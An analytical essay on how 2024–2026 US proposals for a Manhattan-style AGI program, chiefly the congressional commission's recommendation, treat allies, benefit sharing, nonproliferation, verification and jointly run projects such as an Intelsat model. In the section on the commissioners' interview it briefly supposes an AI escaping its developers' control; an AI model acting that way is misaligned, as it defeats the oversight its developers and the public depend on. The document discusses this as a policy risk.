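# How US AGI Crash-Program Proposals of 2024–2025 Treat International Governance

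## The proposals and the forms an international arrangement could take

In 2024 and 2025, several authors and one congressional commission proposed that the United States launch a national effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before China. The best-known official version is the first recommendation in the *2024 Report to Congress* by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan advisory body. The Commission asked Congress to fund a program like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. Its recommendation contains no international step, neither a role for allies nor anything to settle with China once the United States has the capability. Elsewhere in the report, the Commission calls for a US-led coalition on trade and investment policy and for multilateral support of export controls, but it does not connect either to the AGI program.

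*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites the recommendation as its example of a government that may want more control over AI development. Almost two years after the recommendation appeared, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) still treats it as a leading sign that Americans believe a race is under way. Most other authors who discuss such a program do describe some arrangement with the rest of the world, but they disagree about which states it should include and whether it can wait until one country has won the race.

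### Terms

The Commission defines AGI as AI that is as good as or better than humans across all cognitive domains, and adds that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second part is much stronger and comes close to what others call superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines roughly as AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

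Authors define AGI differently. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) requires AGI to match the most capable humans, but only at economically relevant cognitive tasks. MacAskill's later note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), adds that the AI must do the work more cheaply. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, finds the term imprecise and prefers "powerful AI". Rendall and colleagues mention that a few writers think AGI has already arrived, a claim that depends heavily on the definition used.

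Whether a state is racing to build AGI or superintelligence also affects how hard an international agreement is to reach. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, focus on superintelligence because it is the clearest example of a technology that could give a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. They point out that with AGI, a state might gain more by spreading the technology through its economy than by building it first. A rival that expects to catch up has less reason to panic than one that expects permanent defeat, so fear is a greater obstacle to an agreement about superintelligence.

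A crash program is a state-backed effort to build AGI or superintelligence as fast as possible. The usual comparison is the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime program in which the US Army built the atomic bomb, largely through contractors. DuPont, for example, was the prime construction contractor at the Hanford plutonium site, according to the Linda Hall Library's *The Atomic Age*. The project employed 130,000 workers at its peak and had spent $2.2 billion by the end of the war (Fehner and Gosling, 2012, *The Manhattan Project*, a US Department of Energy history). Authors cite it as proof that a government can turn a scientific possibility into a weapon within a few years. They also cite it because it began from the fear that a hostile state would build the bomb first, although Nazi Germany had in fact made little progress, as Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* notes.

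### The documents

Apart from the Commission's report, the debate consists mainly of six documents by private authors. The earliest is *Situational Awareness*, an essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose chapter *IV. The Project* covers a government program. Amodei followed with the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. *The AGI Entente Delusion*, by the physicist Max Tegmark, attacks the strategy that Amodei and the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, call the "entente". Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI interviewed more than 100 specialists about how a national project might work and reported their findings in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025).

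| Date | Author | Type of document | Thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner | Essay series | The US government will end up in charge of building superintelligence, and should lead a coalition of democracies. |
| October 2024 | Amodei | Essay | A coalition of democracies should gain military superiority through AI and offer others a share of the benefits. |
| November 2024 | Commission | Annual report to Congress | Congress should fund a crash program to acquire AGI. |
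| December 2024 (online January 2025) | Katzke and Futerman | Research paper | The assumptions that favor a race to superintelligence also make the race self-defeating, so states should cooperate. |
| March 2025 | Hendrycks and colleagues | Strategy paper | Rivals will sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, and the threat of this can deter such bids. |
| March 2025 | MacAskill and Hadshar | Research report | Intelsat, the international satellite organization, is a useful model for a multilateral AGI project. |
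| April 2025 | Harris and Harris | Investigative report, partly redacted | A US superintelligence project needs far better security and a lasting lead over China. |

### Five forms of arrangement

An international arrangement is any rule or institution that lets states other than the builder share in, limit or check AGI. The proposals contain five forms: partnership among allies, benefit sharing, nonproliferation rules, a verified limit between rivals, and a jointly run project. Authors often conflate these forms, but they require very different things of the state that holds the technology.

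In a partnership among allies, states pool their resources to build the technology and agree on how they may use it. Aschenbrenner's example is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, a secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt combined British and American work on nuclear weapons. Each country promised not to use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. On paper, this gave Britain, the junior partner, a veto over the bomb's use, but it offered nothing to countries outside the pact.

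Benefit sharing gives outsiders some of what the technology produces but leaves the decisions to the builder. Under the Atoms for Peace program, which President Eisenhower announced in 1953, the United States offered other countries civilian nuclear technology while keeping its own weapons. For AI, the benefit might be cheap but restricted access to the finished models, one of the things MacAskill would give to countries outside a joint project. Harris and Harris would share benefits with allies partly to keep them aligned with American policy, so allies could lose those benefits if they stopped supporting that policy.

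Nonproliferation rules keep a dangerous capability from spreading beyond the states that already hold it. In the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. Aschenbrenner models a bargain on this treaty, Atoms for Peace and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Other countries would get the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise that the United States will not use it offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects. But a government can easily impose the restriction without providing the benefits, since it can withhold chips from another country and offer nothing in exchange.

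Hendrycks and colleagues and Aschenbrenner both propose forms of nonproliferation, but their rules are meant to stop different actors, and a Chinese government would view them very differently. Hendrycks and colleagues want to stop terrorists and small pariah states, and want governments to track AI chips much as they track fissile material. China could help enforce such rules. Aschenbrenner's bargain would ask every country that accepts it, including non-democracies, to leave superintelligence to the American-led coalition.

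Under a verified limit, rival states, including the leader, accept the same ceiling and can check each other's compliance. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of ground-launched missiles and to admit each other's inspectors. Katzke and Futerman want a similar agreement not to pursue superintelligence, with mechanisms to verify compliance. Harris and Harris point out that Russia began to violate the missile treaty systematically in the mid-2000s, and they cite this as a reason not to rely on trust. However, the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the violations are stronger evidence against relying on unverified promises than against verification. Harris and Harris would also have a US project develop tamper-proof monitoring for AI chips, to make diplomacy possible later.

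In a jointly run project, several governments own the organization that builds AGI and vote on what it does. MacAskill and Hadshar cite Intelsat, which the United States, European nations, Canada, Japan and Australia founded in 1964 to run a global communications satellite system. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the initial rules guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions required the US votes plus another 12.5%, so Washington could block any decision but could not make the most important ones alone. Under permanent agreements that took effect in 1973, the members capped the US share at 40%. The Soviet Union stayed out and launched a small rival system. A jointly run project can therefore be limited to allies. Compared with a pact like the Quebec Agreement, it adds a standing institution in which members have formal votes.

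Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a prominent idea named by Hendrycks and colleagues, fits none of the five forms. It is the claim that fear of preventive sabotage by rivals will deter any state from bidding for AI dominance, without any shared rule or institution. Its proponents also recommend measures to keep the standoff stable, such as transparency into datacenters. If rivals agreed on those measures, they would be part of the way to a verified limit.

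Proposals can also combine forms. MacAskill's 2026 note describes a joint project, a nonproliferation rule and a benefit-sharing scheme in one treaty. Nine founding countries would run the project. Other countries that stopped training frontier models would receive restricted access to the AI, a share of the equity and a commitment that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Calling this an "international project" tells readers little about how much power the United States would surrender.

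### What to ask of each proposal

Five questions show the differences more clearly than the labels do: who is included, what outsiders are offered, when they are offered it, who checks compliance, and what makes the builder give up control.

Members of an international project can have different amounts of power over it. The Quebec Agreement gave Britain a say over the use of atomic weapons. Founding members of Intelsat each had a block of votes, but these mattered only when the United States needed support from other members. A country might also supply chips or engineers to an AI project without having any formal say in its decisions. Understanding an arrangement therefore requires knowing which decisions each member can block, as well as who the members are.

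For outsiders, material benefits and security are separate goods. Access to a model or a share of its profits may satisfy a country that mainly fears being left behind economically. It does much less for a nuclear-armed rival that fears domination, since benefits such as cheap medicine would not make up for the loss of its deterrent. Such a rival would want assurance that the builder will not use the technology against it. This runs into the commitment problem, because the rival will not believe a promise that the builder will later be able, and tempted, to break.

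Timing affects that problem. Before anyone has the technology, each state could still lose the race and so has some reason to want limits. Once one state has it, that state would have to give up its advantage. Roosevelt and Churchill made their agreement nearly two years before the first atomic test, and Intelsat's founders signed theirs the year before its first satellite went up. By contrast, Bernard Baruch presented the first American plan for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations in June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima. Fehner and Gosling recount that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it wanted its own nuclear weapons and would not give up its veto, while the United States refused to surrender its deterrent without adequate controls. These cases differ in too many other ways to prove that early offers succeed and late ones fail (Britain was an ally, and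 communications satellites raised no fear of conquest), but they are reason enough to check whether each proposal says when it would seek an agreement.

Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply. An international agency could do the checking, as in Baruch's plan, which would have given a new authority the power to license and inspect nuclear projects. MAIM depends largely on rivals' intelligence services instead. A third option is monitoring equipment built into the chips. Each option would require the builder to reveal something different, and a state that fears theft or sabotage will resist showing outsiders its datacenters.

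The hardest part is giving the builder a reason to share, and Intelsat is a useful case because the United States could have gone ahead alone. It had the technology, and COMSAT, the American company that managed the system, raised $200 million from investors in an oversubscribed share offering. MacAskill and Hadshar find no substantial foreign pressure behind the decision to share. The United States wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, which imposing the system on other countries would have spoiled, and it needed foreign consent for ground stations. It also promised to renegotiate later in order to get favorable terms quickly, and it lost its majority in the renegotiation.

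A state close to superintelligence might also share control because it depends on allied chip factories, expects sabotage, or doubts that it can control what it is building. Some of these reasons could disappear once the project succeeds. A proposal that relies on them has to explain what would hold the state to the arrangement afterward.

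## Programs that stop at national control

The Commission's AGI recommendation is only a few lines long. Congress would fund a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI and give the executive branch the authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It would also direct the secretary of defense to give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a "DX" rating, the highest priority in US defense purchasing. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, the chapter of the 2024 report that contains the recommendation, lists it first but gives it no budget, deadline or lead agency.

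Multiyear contracts matter because Congress usually funds agencies one year at a time. A company deciding whether to build a multibillion-dollar data center wants to know that its customer will still be paying in the fourth year. The authority the Commission proposes would let the government commit to that.

The companies would stay private. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to his colleagues, told the news site Axios in February 2025 that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the Commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He noted that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program also relied on contracts with industry. In the Manhattan Project, however, the Army also owned the plants, directed the work and decided who could know about it. The Commission does not say whether the government would direct an AGI project,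 own the resulting models or keep them secret. These decisions would limit what the United States could later offer other countries, since a government cannot easily promise to share or restrict a system that a private company owns.

### How a DX rating works

The rating comes from the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of Commerce Department rules based on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The rules let the government rate orders that serve national defense. A company in the United States must generally accept a rated order, and must fill it before unrated ones if it cannot deliver everything on time. There are two ratings, DO and DX, and DX orders take priority over DO orders. When the company buys parts for a rated order, it must use the same rating, so its suppliers must also give those parts priority.

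Suppose a manufacturer can finish ten large transformers this year and has promised six to an electric utility and four to the Navy under a DO rating. A DX order then arrives for eight transformers for an AI data center. If all the delivery dates conflict, the data center gets eight, the Navy gets two, and the utility gets none until the manufacturer can build more.

Only the secretary or deputy secretary of defense can approve a DX rating, and few programs have one. In 2007 Robert Gates, then defense secretary, approved it for the mine-resistant trucks that US troops needed in Iraq. The "artificial intelligence ecosystem" is a much broader category that could include chips, memory, cooling systems and power equipment, and the Commission does not define its limits. A broad category also weakens the rating, because DX orders have no priority over one another.

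The rating has no legal force over suppliers abroad, a serious limitation for AI. American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design the most advanced chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, according to the Commission's chapter. A DX order could put the government first among Nvidia's customers, but it could not compel TSMC to produce more chips or to serve Nvidia first. Even a purely national program would therefore depend on a foreign manufacturer, and the recommendation includes nothing on securing its cooperation.

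### What the recommendation leaves out

The AGI recommendation omits allies and any settlement with China, and it sets no safety condition. Its only end point is the acquisition of AGI. It does not cover who could use the system afterward, whether the race would then stop, or what the United States would do about a Chinese project a few months behind.

The Commission does not mention allies in its AGI recommendation, but it does elsewhere in the same list. It recommends that the United States develop and commercialize quantum technology "unilaterally or with key international partners", and asks for a supply-chain plan to ensure that America leads along with its allies. The quantum wording is not a commitment to cooperate, but it shows that the Commission could have raised the option for AGI in a few words, so brevity does not explain the omission.

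Elsewhere in the report, international cooperation is mainly a way to deny technology to China. In one of its ten key recommendations, the Commission calls for the president to appoint a senior official to win other countries' support for export controls. The president would also create a task force to find ways of limiting China's access to advanced technology, and the task force could propose "new authorities, institutions, or international arrangements". In the terms of the previous section, these would be nonproliferation rules that restrict a rival but not the United States. The proposed coalition on trade and investment is also a response to China.

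The chapter does discuss talks with China, in a text box at the end of its survey of civilian AI. At the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023, China agreed with the European Union, the United States and 26 other countries on a common approach to identifying and reducing AI risks. That same month, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on advanced AI, and US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024. China also supported a US-led, nonbinding UN resolution on AI.

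The Commission regards all this as "surface-level engagement" and points out that China has made few firm commitments on military AI. In a 2021 position paper, China urged countries not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, but made an exception for "legitimate national defense capabilities", which the Commission thinks could cover an invasion of Taiwan. China also declined to support an American-led declaration on responsible military use. In May 2024, a US official invited China and Russia to commit to human control of nuclear weapons, but Chinese officials gave no public answer.

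This is a reasonable basis for doubting that an agreement would be easy, but part of it was out of date on publication. The report covers events up to October 11, 2024. On November 16, three days before its release, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which was the commitment the Commission had cited as missing. The statement was not a treaty and had no means of verification.

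More importantly, the Commission never connects its doubts about Chinese promises to its AGI program. It could have argued that China will accept limits only after the United States has won, or that no agreement is possible and America must rely on superiority. Either argument would have been a position on international governance. The chapter also contains support for a third position, since arms control often starts from shared fears. It reports that experts in both countries fear that AI in military decision-making could speed up a crisis, and that Chinese policy specialists favor keeping humans involved in decisions about nuclear weapons.

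The Commission's chapter also cites Project 596, the national effort through which China built an atomic bomb by 1964, as an early case of Chinese "techno-nationalism". The project is just as relevant to the Manhattan Project comparison, because it shows that building the bomb first did not prevent rivals from getting it. The Soviet Union had one within about four years of Hiroshima, and China within twenty. An American government that acquired AGI first would probably face the same problem, unless its lead was decisive and it was willing to use that lead to stop everyone else.

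The Commission's best defense is its mandate. Congress created it to report on the national security implications of trade and economic relations with China and to recommend legislative and administrative action. Diplomacy belongs mainly to the president. A body with this task could reasonably tell Congress what to fund and leave negotiations to others.

This explains why the Commission did not draft a treaty, but it does less to explain why the Commission said nothing at all about international governance. The commissioners were willing to ask Congress to direct the president's diplomacy on export controls, where they wanted foreign support. Their proposal for a crash program to build AGI had also already gone beyond a mandate about trade. They could have added a line asking the executive branch to plan for what would follow if the program succeeded.

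### The answer on loss of control

Axios asked the commissioners about the fear that humans could lose control of AGI. Kuiken replied that most people would rather the United States government had the capability, and that he would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week". He acknowledged risks along the way and said that "we're gonna have to confront those issues". Randall Schriver, then the Commission's vice chair, said that the Trump administration was not "completely allergic" to regulation in this field. He worried more about complacency while China surged ahead.

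Axios had asked Kuiken about a system that nobody controls, but his preference is about who should own a system that its owner does control. An AI that escaped its American developers would not be safer for having been built in a democracy. His answer makes more sense if someone is bound to build AGI soon, because a democratic government might be the builder most likely to take the risks seriously. But racing leaves less time to do so, and the argument holds only if China really is about to build AGI itself.

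### Whether China is racing to AGI

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters in a story carried by ThePrint that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely replied in *China Hawks Are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024) that the Commission's report offered no evidence for this.

The chapter's text supports Lovely. In more than 25 pages on AI, it never mentions AGI outside the recommendation itself. It documents a large national effort in AI generally. China's government adopted a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. By one estimate, its state-led investment in semiconductors since 2014 exceeds $150 billion. An "AI+" initiative is meant to spread the technology through the economy, and the military is buying AI for autonomous vehicles and surveillance.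 None of this requires AGI, and some of it suggests that Beijing cares more about using existing AI than about developing AGI.

By the Commission's own account, China was also behind. The chapter cites an estimate that Chinese manufacturers trailed the leaders by about five years in high-volume production of the most advanced logic chips. Industry insiders put Chinese generative AI at least a year behind American models, and the chairman of Alibaba said two years. The chapter also contains small technical errors, such as a reference to "ChatGPT-3" (OpenAI's model was GPT-3, and ChatGPT was a later product). These errors don't affect the argument, but they suggest that specialists may not have reviewed the chapter closely.

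Given the gap in the evidence, Kuiken told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was further ahead than they had thought. He gained some support in January 2025, two months after the report came out, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones. The release made estimates that China was two years behind look much too long. DeepSeek's founder has also named AGI as the company's goal.

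A company's ambition is still different from a state crash program. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that AGI is not Chinese policymakers' goal. He said they are pursuing AI at every level, from chips to applications, because they want to use it (Chan, 2026). The commissioners received classified briefings and could put their findings in a classified annex, so they may have had information that outsiders lack. But Helberg made his claim in public, and readers of the public report cannot weigh classified evidence.

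The dispute matters for what comes after a program as well as for whether to start one. If China's government mainly wants useful AI, it may accept an agreement that limits the pursuit of superintelligence but not ordinary applications. A declared American race could make such an agreement unattainable by persuading Beijing that it needs its own program. Kuiken's advice to prepare for surprise guards against underestimating China, but it does not address the risk of provoking a Chinese program.

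### The 2025 and 2026 reports

The public recommendations in the next year's report do not repeat the call for an AGI program. The *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) has 28 entries, and the eighth refers to a classified annex on advanced technology competition between the United States and China. The Commission could have renewed the proposal there, so its absence from the public list does not prove that the Commission dropped it.

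The public entries on AI deal with narrower problems. One would move American companies from selling advanced chips abroad to renting them, so that foreign customers could use chips above a certain level of performance only through the cloud. Businesses in countries of concern, including China, could also rent computing power if the cloud company checked who they were and reported suspicious activity. This would put cloud access under supervision, whereas a year earlier the Commission had treated it chiefly as a loophole. The 2024 chapter describes how iFlytek, a Chinese voice-recognition company under US sanctions, rented the Nvidia chips it was not allowed to buy.

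Renting gives outsiders access that the United States can withdraw. This is closer to an international arrangement than anything in the AGI recommendation, and the technology the Commission wants for tracking exported chips could in principle help verify an agreement. However, the Commission proposes both measures for enforcement, and China would be a monitored customer with no say over the rules.

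Another entry, on autonomous systems including robots and drones, weakens the defense based on the Commission's mandate. Among other tasks, it would have the State Department "lead allied coordination on autonomous weapons arms control", so the Commission could evidently include arms control in a recommendation about AI. The coordination is among allies, however, and the entry doesn't mention talks with China.

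In 2026 the Commission shifted its attention further toward the AI that China already has. *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper the Commission published in March, still uses the 2024 definition of AGI, but it examines how freely available Chinese models and Chinese manufacturing strengthen each other. Cheap open models make it easier to deploy AI in factories, logistics and robots, which produces real-world data. On this view, China could gain a great deal from AI without having the most capable model, which makes "racing to and acquiring" AGI look like an incomplete strategy.

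The latest report came out on November 18, 2026, with 30 recommendations. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language news summary that covers only some of them, mentions no AGI program. It describes two AI proposals. The first would require independent security assessments and time-limited permits before anyone in the United States could use Chinese open-weight models (which users can download and run themselves) in critical infrastructure or other sensitive settings. The second would make exporters certify that selling advanced AI chips to China does not use up manufacturing capacity that America needs. Like the DX rating, this second proposal is meant to give American AI developers priority, but it would do so by restricting exports.

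A change of leadership does not explain the shift. Schriver and Kuiken, who defended the AGI program in 2025, have since become the Commission's chair and vice chair, according to the opening statements published with the *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026). In July 2026 commissioners visited Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou, where they discussed AI and other topics with Chinese officials, think tanks and companies. According to ChinaTechNews in *US congressional group plans annual visits to China after trade trip* (2026), Kuiken said the Commission wants to return at least once a year. These were fact-finding visits by an advisory body with no power to negotiate, but in the year of the AGI recommendation the Commission's official foreign travel had been to Taiwan and Japan.

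### A more detailed plan

Harris and Harris, in *America's Superintelligence Project*, address many of the practical questions the Commission leaves to the executive branch. Their main concern is security. They conclude that today's leading AI data centers could not withstand a determined attack by a foreign state, and that China could steal the models or disable the facilities. Many critical components come mostly from China, so replacements are slow to obtain. One attack, whose details they redact, would cost about $20,000 and could put a $2 billion data center out of action for six months to a year.

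If that estimate is roughly right, a crash program that only buys more chips and buildings would mainly create more targets. Harris and Harris therefore want the government to build security into the project from the start. They also want the United States to be able to act against rival projects to slow them down. A country that plans such attacks should expect rivals to attack it too, so their plan comes close to the mutual sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues predict.

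They discuss other countries more fully than the Commission does, but most of that discussion is secondary to keeping the lead. The exception is their proposal for tamper-proof chip monitoring, because the same equipment could one day let China check the United States. Their emphasis on secrecy would make such checks harder. Data centers designed to be hidden from Chinese intelligence would be hard to open to Chinese inspectors, and engineers would need to plan for inspection before the facilities were built.

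### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the federal program that has most openly borrowed the Manhattan Project comparison, but it has a different aim. President Trump launched it in November 2025 with an executive order that describes it as comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order puts it under the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories grew out of the wartime project. The department is to use its supercomputers and the government's scientific data to train AI models for research, and to build AI agents that can test hypotheses and automate experiments. The order gave the department 60 days to identify at least 20 scientific and technological challenges, and 270 days to show a first working version of the system on at least one of them.

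The order never mentions AGI. Like the Commission's program, it relies on private companies, and within a month the department had announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. But its purpose is to speed up science in fields such as energy, biotechnology and materials, and it could succeed without the US having a more general AI than China. The order therefore does not carry out the 2024 recommendation, although better research tools could also speed up AI development.

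Unlike the Commission's recommendation, the order directs officials to look for opportunities for international scientific collaboration that would support the mission. Foreign scientists could contribute data or expertise under this clause, but it gives their governments no vote on how the United States uses the results, and it does not address limits or verification. That may be enough for a science program, since laboratories routinely collaborate across borders without a treaty, but a program to acquire AGI would need much more.

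The White House has since adopted more ambitious language. *A Month of Executive Orders and Congressional Disorder* (Capitol Hill Reader, 2026) lists "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence" among the president's actions of September and early October 2026.

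## What allies would receive and decide

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want democracies to develop advanced AI together, and both would give a larger group of countries some of the benefits. Neither explains how the coalition would make decisions. An ally could gain a lot from either plan and still have no say in what the United States builds, how quickly, or what it does with the result.

*Hawkish nationalism vs international AI power*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, makes the distinction explicit by recommending that other countries receive some power over the most capable AI systems as well as a share of their benefits. Suppose an American project wants to train a model that could take over most AI research. An ally with only a right to use the finished models would find out when the model was ready. If the ally also had a right to information, it would find out before training began and could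 object, but Washington could ignore the objection. Only an ally with a binding vote could delay training until the project had run more safety tests.

### Aschenbrenner's two circles

In his chapter on a government project, Aschenbrenner describes an inner circle of democracies and a wider circle of countries that receive benefits. The inner circle would include Britain, because Google DeepMind is based there, and Japan and South Korea, because of their place in the chip supply chain. NATO members and other close allies would add industrial capacity. He expects this group to have more talent and resources than the United States alone and to coordinate on safety and military problems. He also expects the allies to provide checks and balances on the use of superintelligence.

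Checks and balances require allies to be able to stop something, and Aschenbrenner does not specify what. His model, the Quebec Agreement, had a mutual veto between only two countries, whereas NATO has 32 members. If each member could veto any use of superintelligence against an outsider, the coalition might be unable to respond to an attack. If only Britain had a veto, Japan and South Korea would contribute essential parts of the supply chain in return for access and trust. A weighted vote would be a compromise between these options, but he doesn't propose one.

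The forecasts in *Situational Awareness* make this a serious gap. Its chapter "The Free World Must Prevail" argues that militaries without superintelligence would be hopelessly outclassed within years. This would apply to the French or Japanese military as much as to the Chinese one. An ally without its own system would have to rely on American goodwill unless it had some control over the shared one.

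Countries in the wider circle would give up their own superintelligence projects, commit to deploying AI safely, and accept restrictions on applications with military uses. The project would presumably write those rules, since Aschenbrenner gives the wider circle no role in setting them.

Two years after Aschenbrenner wrote, neither the coordinated democratic coalition nor the voluntary merger of AI companies that he had expected had come about, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his forecasts as of May 21, 2026. This does not refute the forecast, because some of his deadlines extend to 2027 or 2028. But without a coalition, allies have had no project in which to negotiate a role.

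### Amodei's growing coalition

Amodei's coalition would begin by securing its supply chain, building AI quickly and restricting its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use the resulting lead to gain military superiority. It would then offer the benefits of powerful AI to more and more countries in return for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. Amodei hopes that even its adversaries would eventually prefer to take the deal.

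Countries in Aschenbrenner's wider circle would receive benefits mainly in return for not building superintelligence, whereas Amodei's beneficiaries would have to offer political support, which is much harder for many countries to give. Chile, for example, has no realistic prospect of building superintelligence, so it would lose little by promising not to. But China is Chile's largest export market, and backing a strategy meant to isolate America's worst adversaries could put that trade at risk.

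The benefits could also make countries dependent. Amodei's "dream scenario" for the developing world has economies growing at perhaps 20% a year with the help of AI. A government whose economy grew that fast on foreign AI would find it very hard to oppose the supplier. Amodei wants the benefits to spread widely, and much of his essay is about curing disease and reducing poverty, but he does not say what would stop the coalition from using access as leverage. His plan expands the group of countries that receive benefits, but he does not say whether a country that supports the coalition would ever help choose its strategy.

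Amodei says his strategy would require close cooperation between democratic governments and private AI companies, and most of the leading companies outside China are American. Even as core members of the coalition, Britain or Japan might have no influence over when these companies train or release a model, unless the US government had authority over those decisions and agreed to share it.

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer, proposed a version in 2024 that puts more obligations on the leading countries. Under "Chips for Peace," the United States and its allies would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems, and stop nonmembers from undercutting either commitment. An ally would at least know that American developers had to follow rules too. But each government would write and enforce its own rules, so the ally's protection would depend on American regulators.

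### How Intelsat moved from US control to shared control

Among these designs, only the one based on Intelsat includes a planned transfer of power from the United States to its partners. According to MacAskill and Hadshar's Forethought report on the satellite organization, members invested capital and received satellite service, a return on their investment, and free access to inventions and technical data. Members could also vote and own ground stations.

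The United States left the UN and the developing countries out of the first negotiations because it expected them to demand one vote per country. The European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, realized that they lacked the technology, and negotiated as a bloc to get the best terms they could. The United States insisted on bringing in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The first talks took place in September 1962, and the parties signed an interim agreement in August 1964.

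| | Interim agreement, signed August 1964 | Permanent agreements, in force February 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| US share of votes | About 60% at first, never below 50.5% | No more than 40%, however much the US used the system |
| Who managed the system | COMSAT, the American company | Intelsat itself, after a transition that ended in 1979 |
| Where members voted | One committee, with votes weighted by use | An assembly with one vote per country, and a board with votes weighted by share |
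| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed through a set procedure |

The interim rules guaranteed the American majority by limiting all later members to a combined 17% of the votes. As new members joined, the founders' shares would shrink in proportion, to no less than 83% of their original size. MacAskill and Hadshar give the original US share as 60.1%, but the quotas attached to the 1964 agreement list 61%. Only the higher figure guarantees a majority, since 83% of 61% is 50.6%, while 83% of 60.1% is just under 50%.

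The United States needed another 12.5% of the votes for fourteen kinds of important decision. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. The United States could then win with the support of Canada, Japan and Australia alone. A united Europe could therefore delay a launch contract for two months but not block it. MacAskill and Hadshar report that members made most decisions unanimously, so the formal votes may have mattered mainly as a reason to compromise.

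The interim agreement also required the United States to convene talks on a permanent agreement and to let every party contribute to the policy. Those talks opened in February 1969 and produced a text in May 1971. Everyone had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, strengthening Europe's position, and the US negotiators had tried to make the interim period as long as possible. They accepted weaker control later because the early decisions mattered most to them, above all which type of satellite to use. The United States wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the equator and could serve poor countries with simpler ground stations. Intelsat adopted them.

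The United States also had power beyond its votes. In 1965 a presidential directive barred US launches of communications satellites outside Intelsat. Europe had no comparable rocket until Ariane first flew in 1979, so for years the Europeans had no independent way to leave, even as their share of the votes grew. The AI equivalent would be American control over the chips and data centers that a joint project ran on.

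### Adapting the model to AGI

MacAskill and Hadshar suggest starting with a few founding countries that have full access to the technology. Other countries could join later with more limited access. Votes would be weighted to keep the United States dominant, and important decisions would require a supermajority. An interim agreement could leave the most difficult questions for later, as Intelsat's did in 1964.

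MacAskill's 2026 note for Forethought is more specific and would give the United States 52% of the votes. He wants the project to have a monopoly on AGI development and to make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. Allied votes help with the second aim, because an American president who wanted to use AGI to take power at home would need to overcome foreign governments as well as domestic opponents. But the United States could win any simple-majority vote alone, so the protection would come from the decisions that need a larger majority and from MacAskill's proposal to divide control of computing power and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) among the members. Dividing control matters because a president could ignore a lost vote if all the weights were in American data centers.

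The transition is the least convincing part of the analogy. The United States could promise to renegotiate Intelsat because it expected to lose its lead. An AGI project might increase its lead if it achieved intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better ones. By the date set for renegotiation, the United States might need its partners less than when it signed. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that Washington may be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance is growing. This weakens their best evidence that a leading state will give up its majority on schedule.

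Military and commercial uses would also be harder to separate with AGI than with satellites. Armed forces built their own classified satellite systems, so Intelsat could remain largely commercial. The same AGI model could design a drug, plan a cyberattack and direct a fleet of drones, so the United States would be reluctant to share it widely. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest limiting full membership, perhaps to the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This would help with trust but leave out Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, whose companies matter more to the chip supply chain than New Zealand's do.

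American dependence on allies makes an AGI agreement more plausible than the satellite precedent suggests. Unlike the satellite program, the American AI industry needs foreign technology, including TSMC's chips and the machines the Dutch company ASML builds to make them. Allies could use this to demand better terms than Europe got in 1964. Their leverage may not last, since the United States could build up its own industry or acquire enough chips to finish the project, so they have a strong reason to settle voting rights before the largest data centers are complete.

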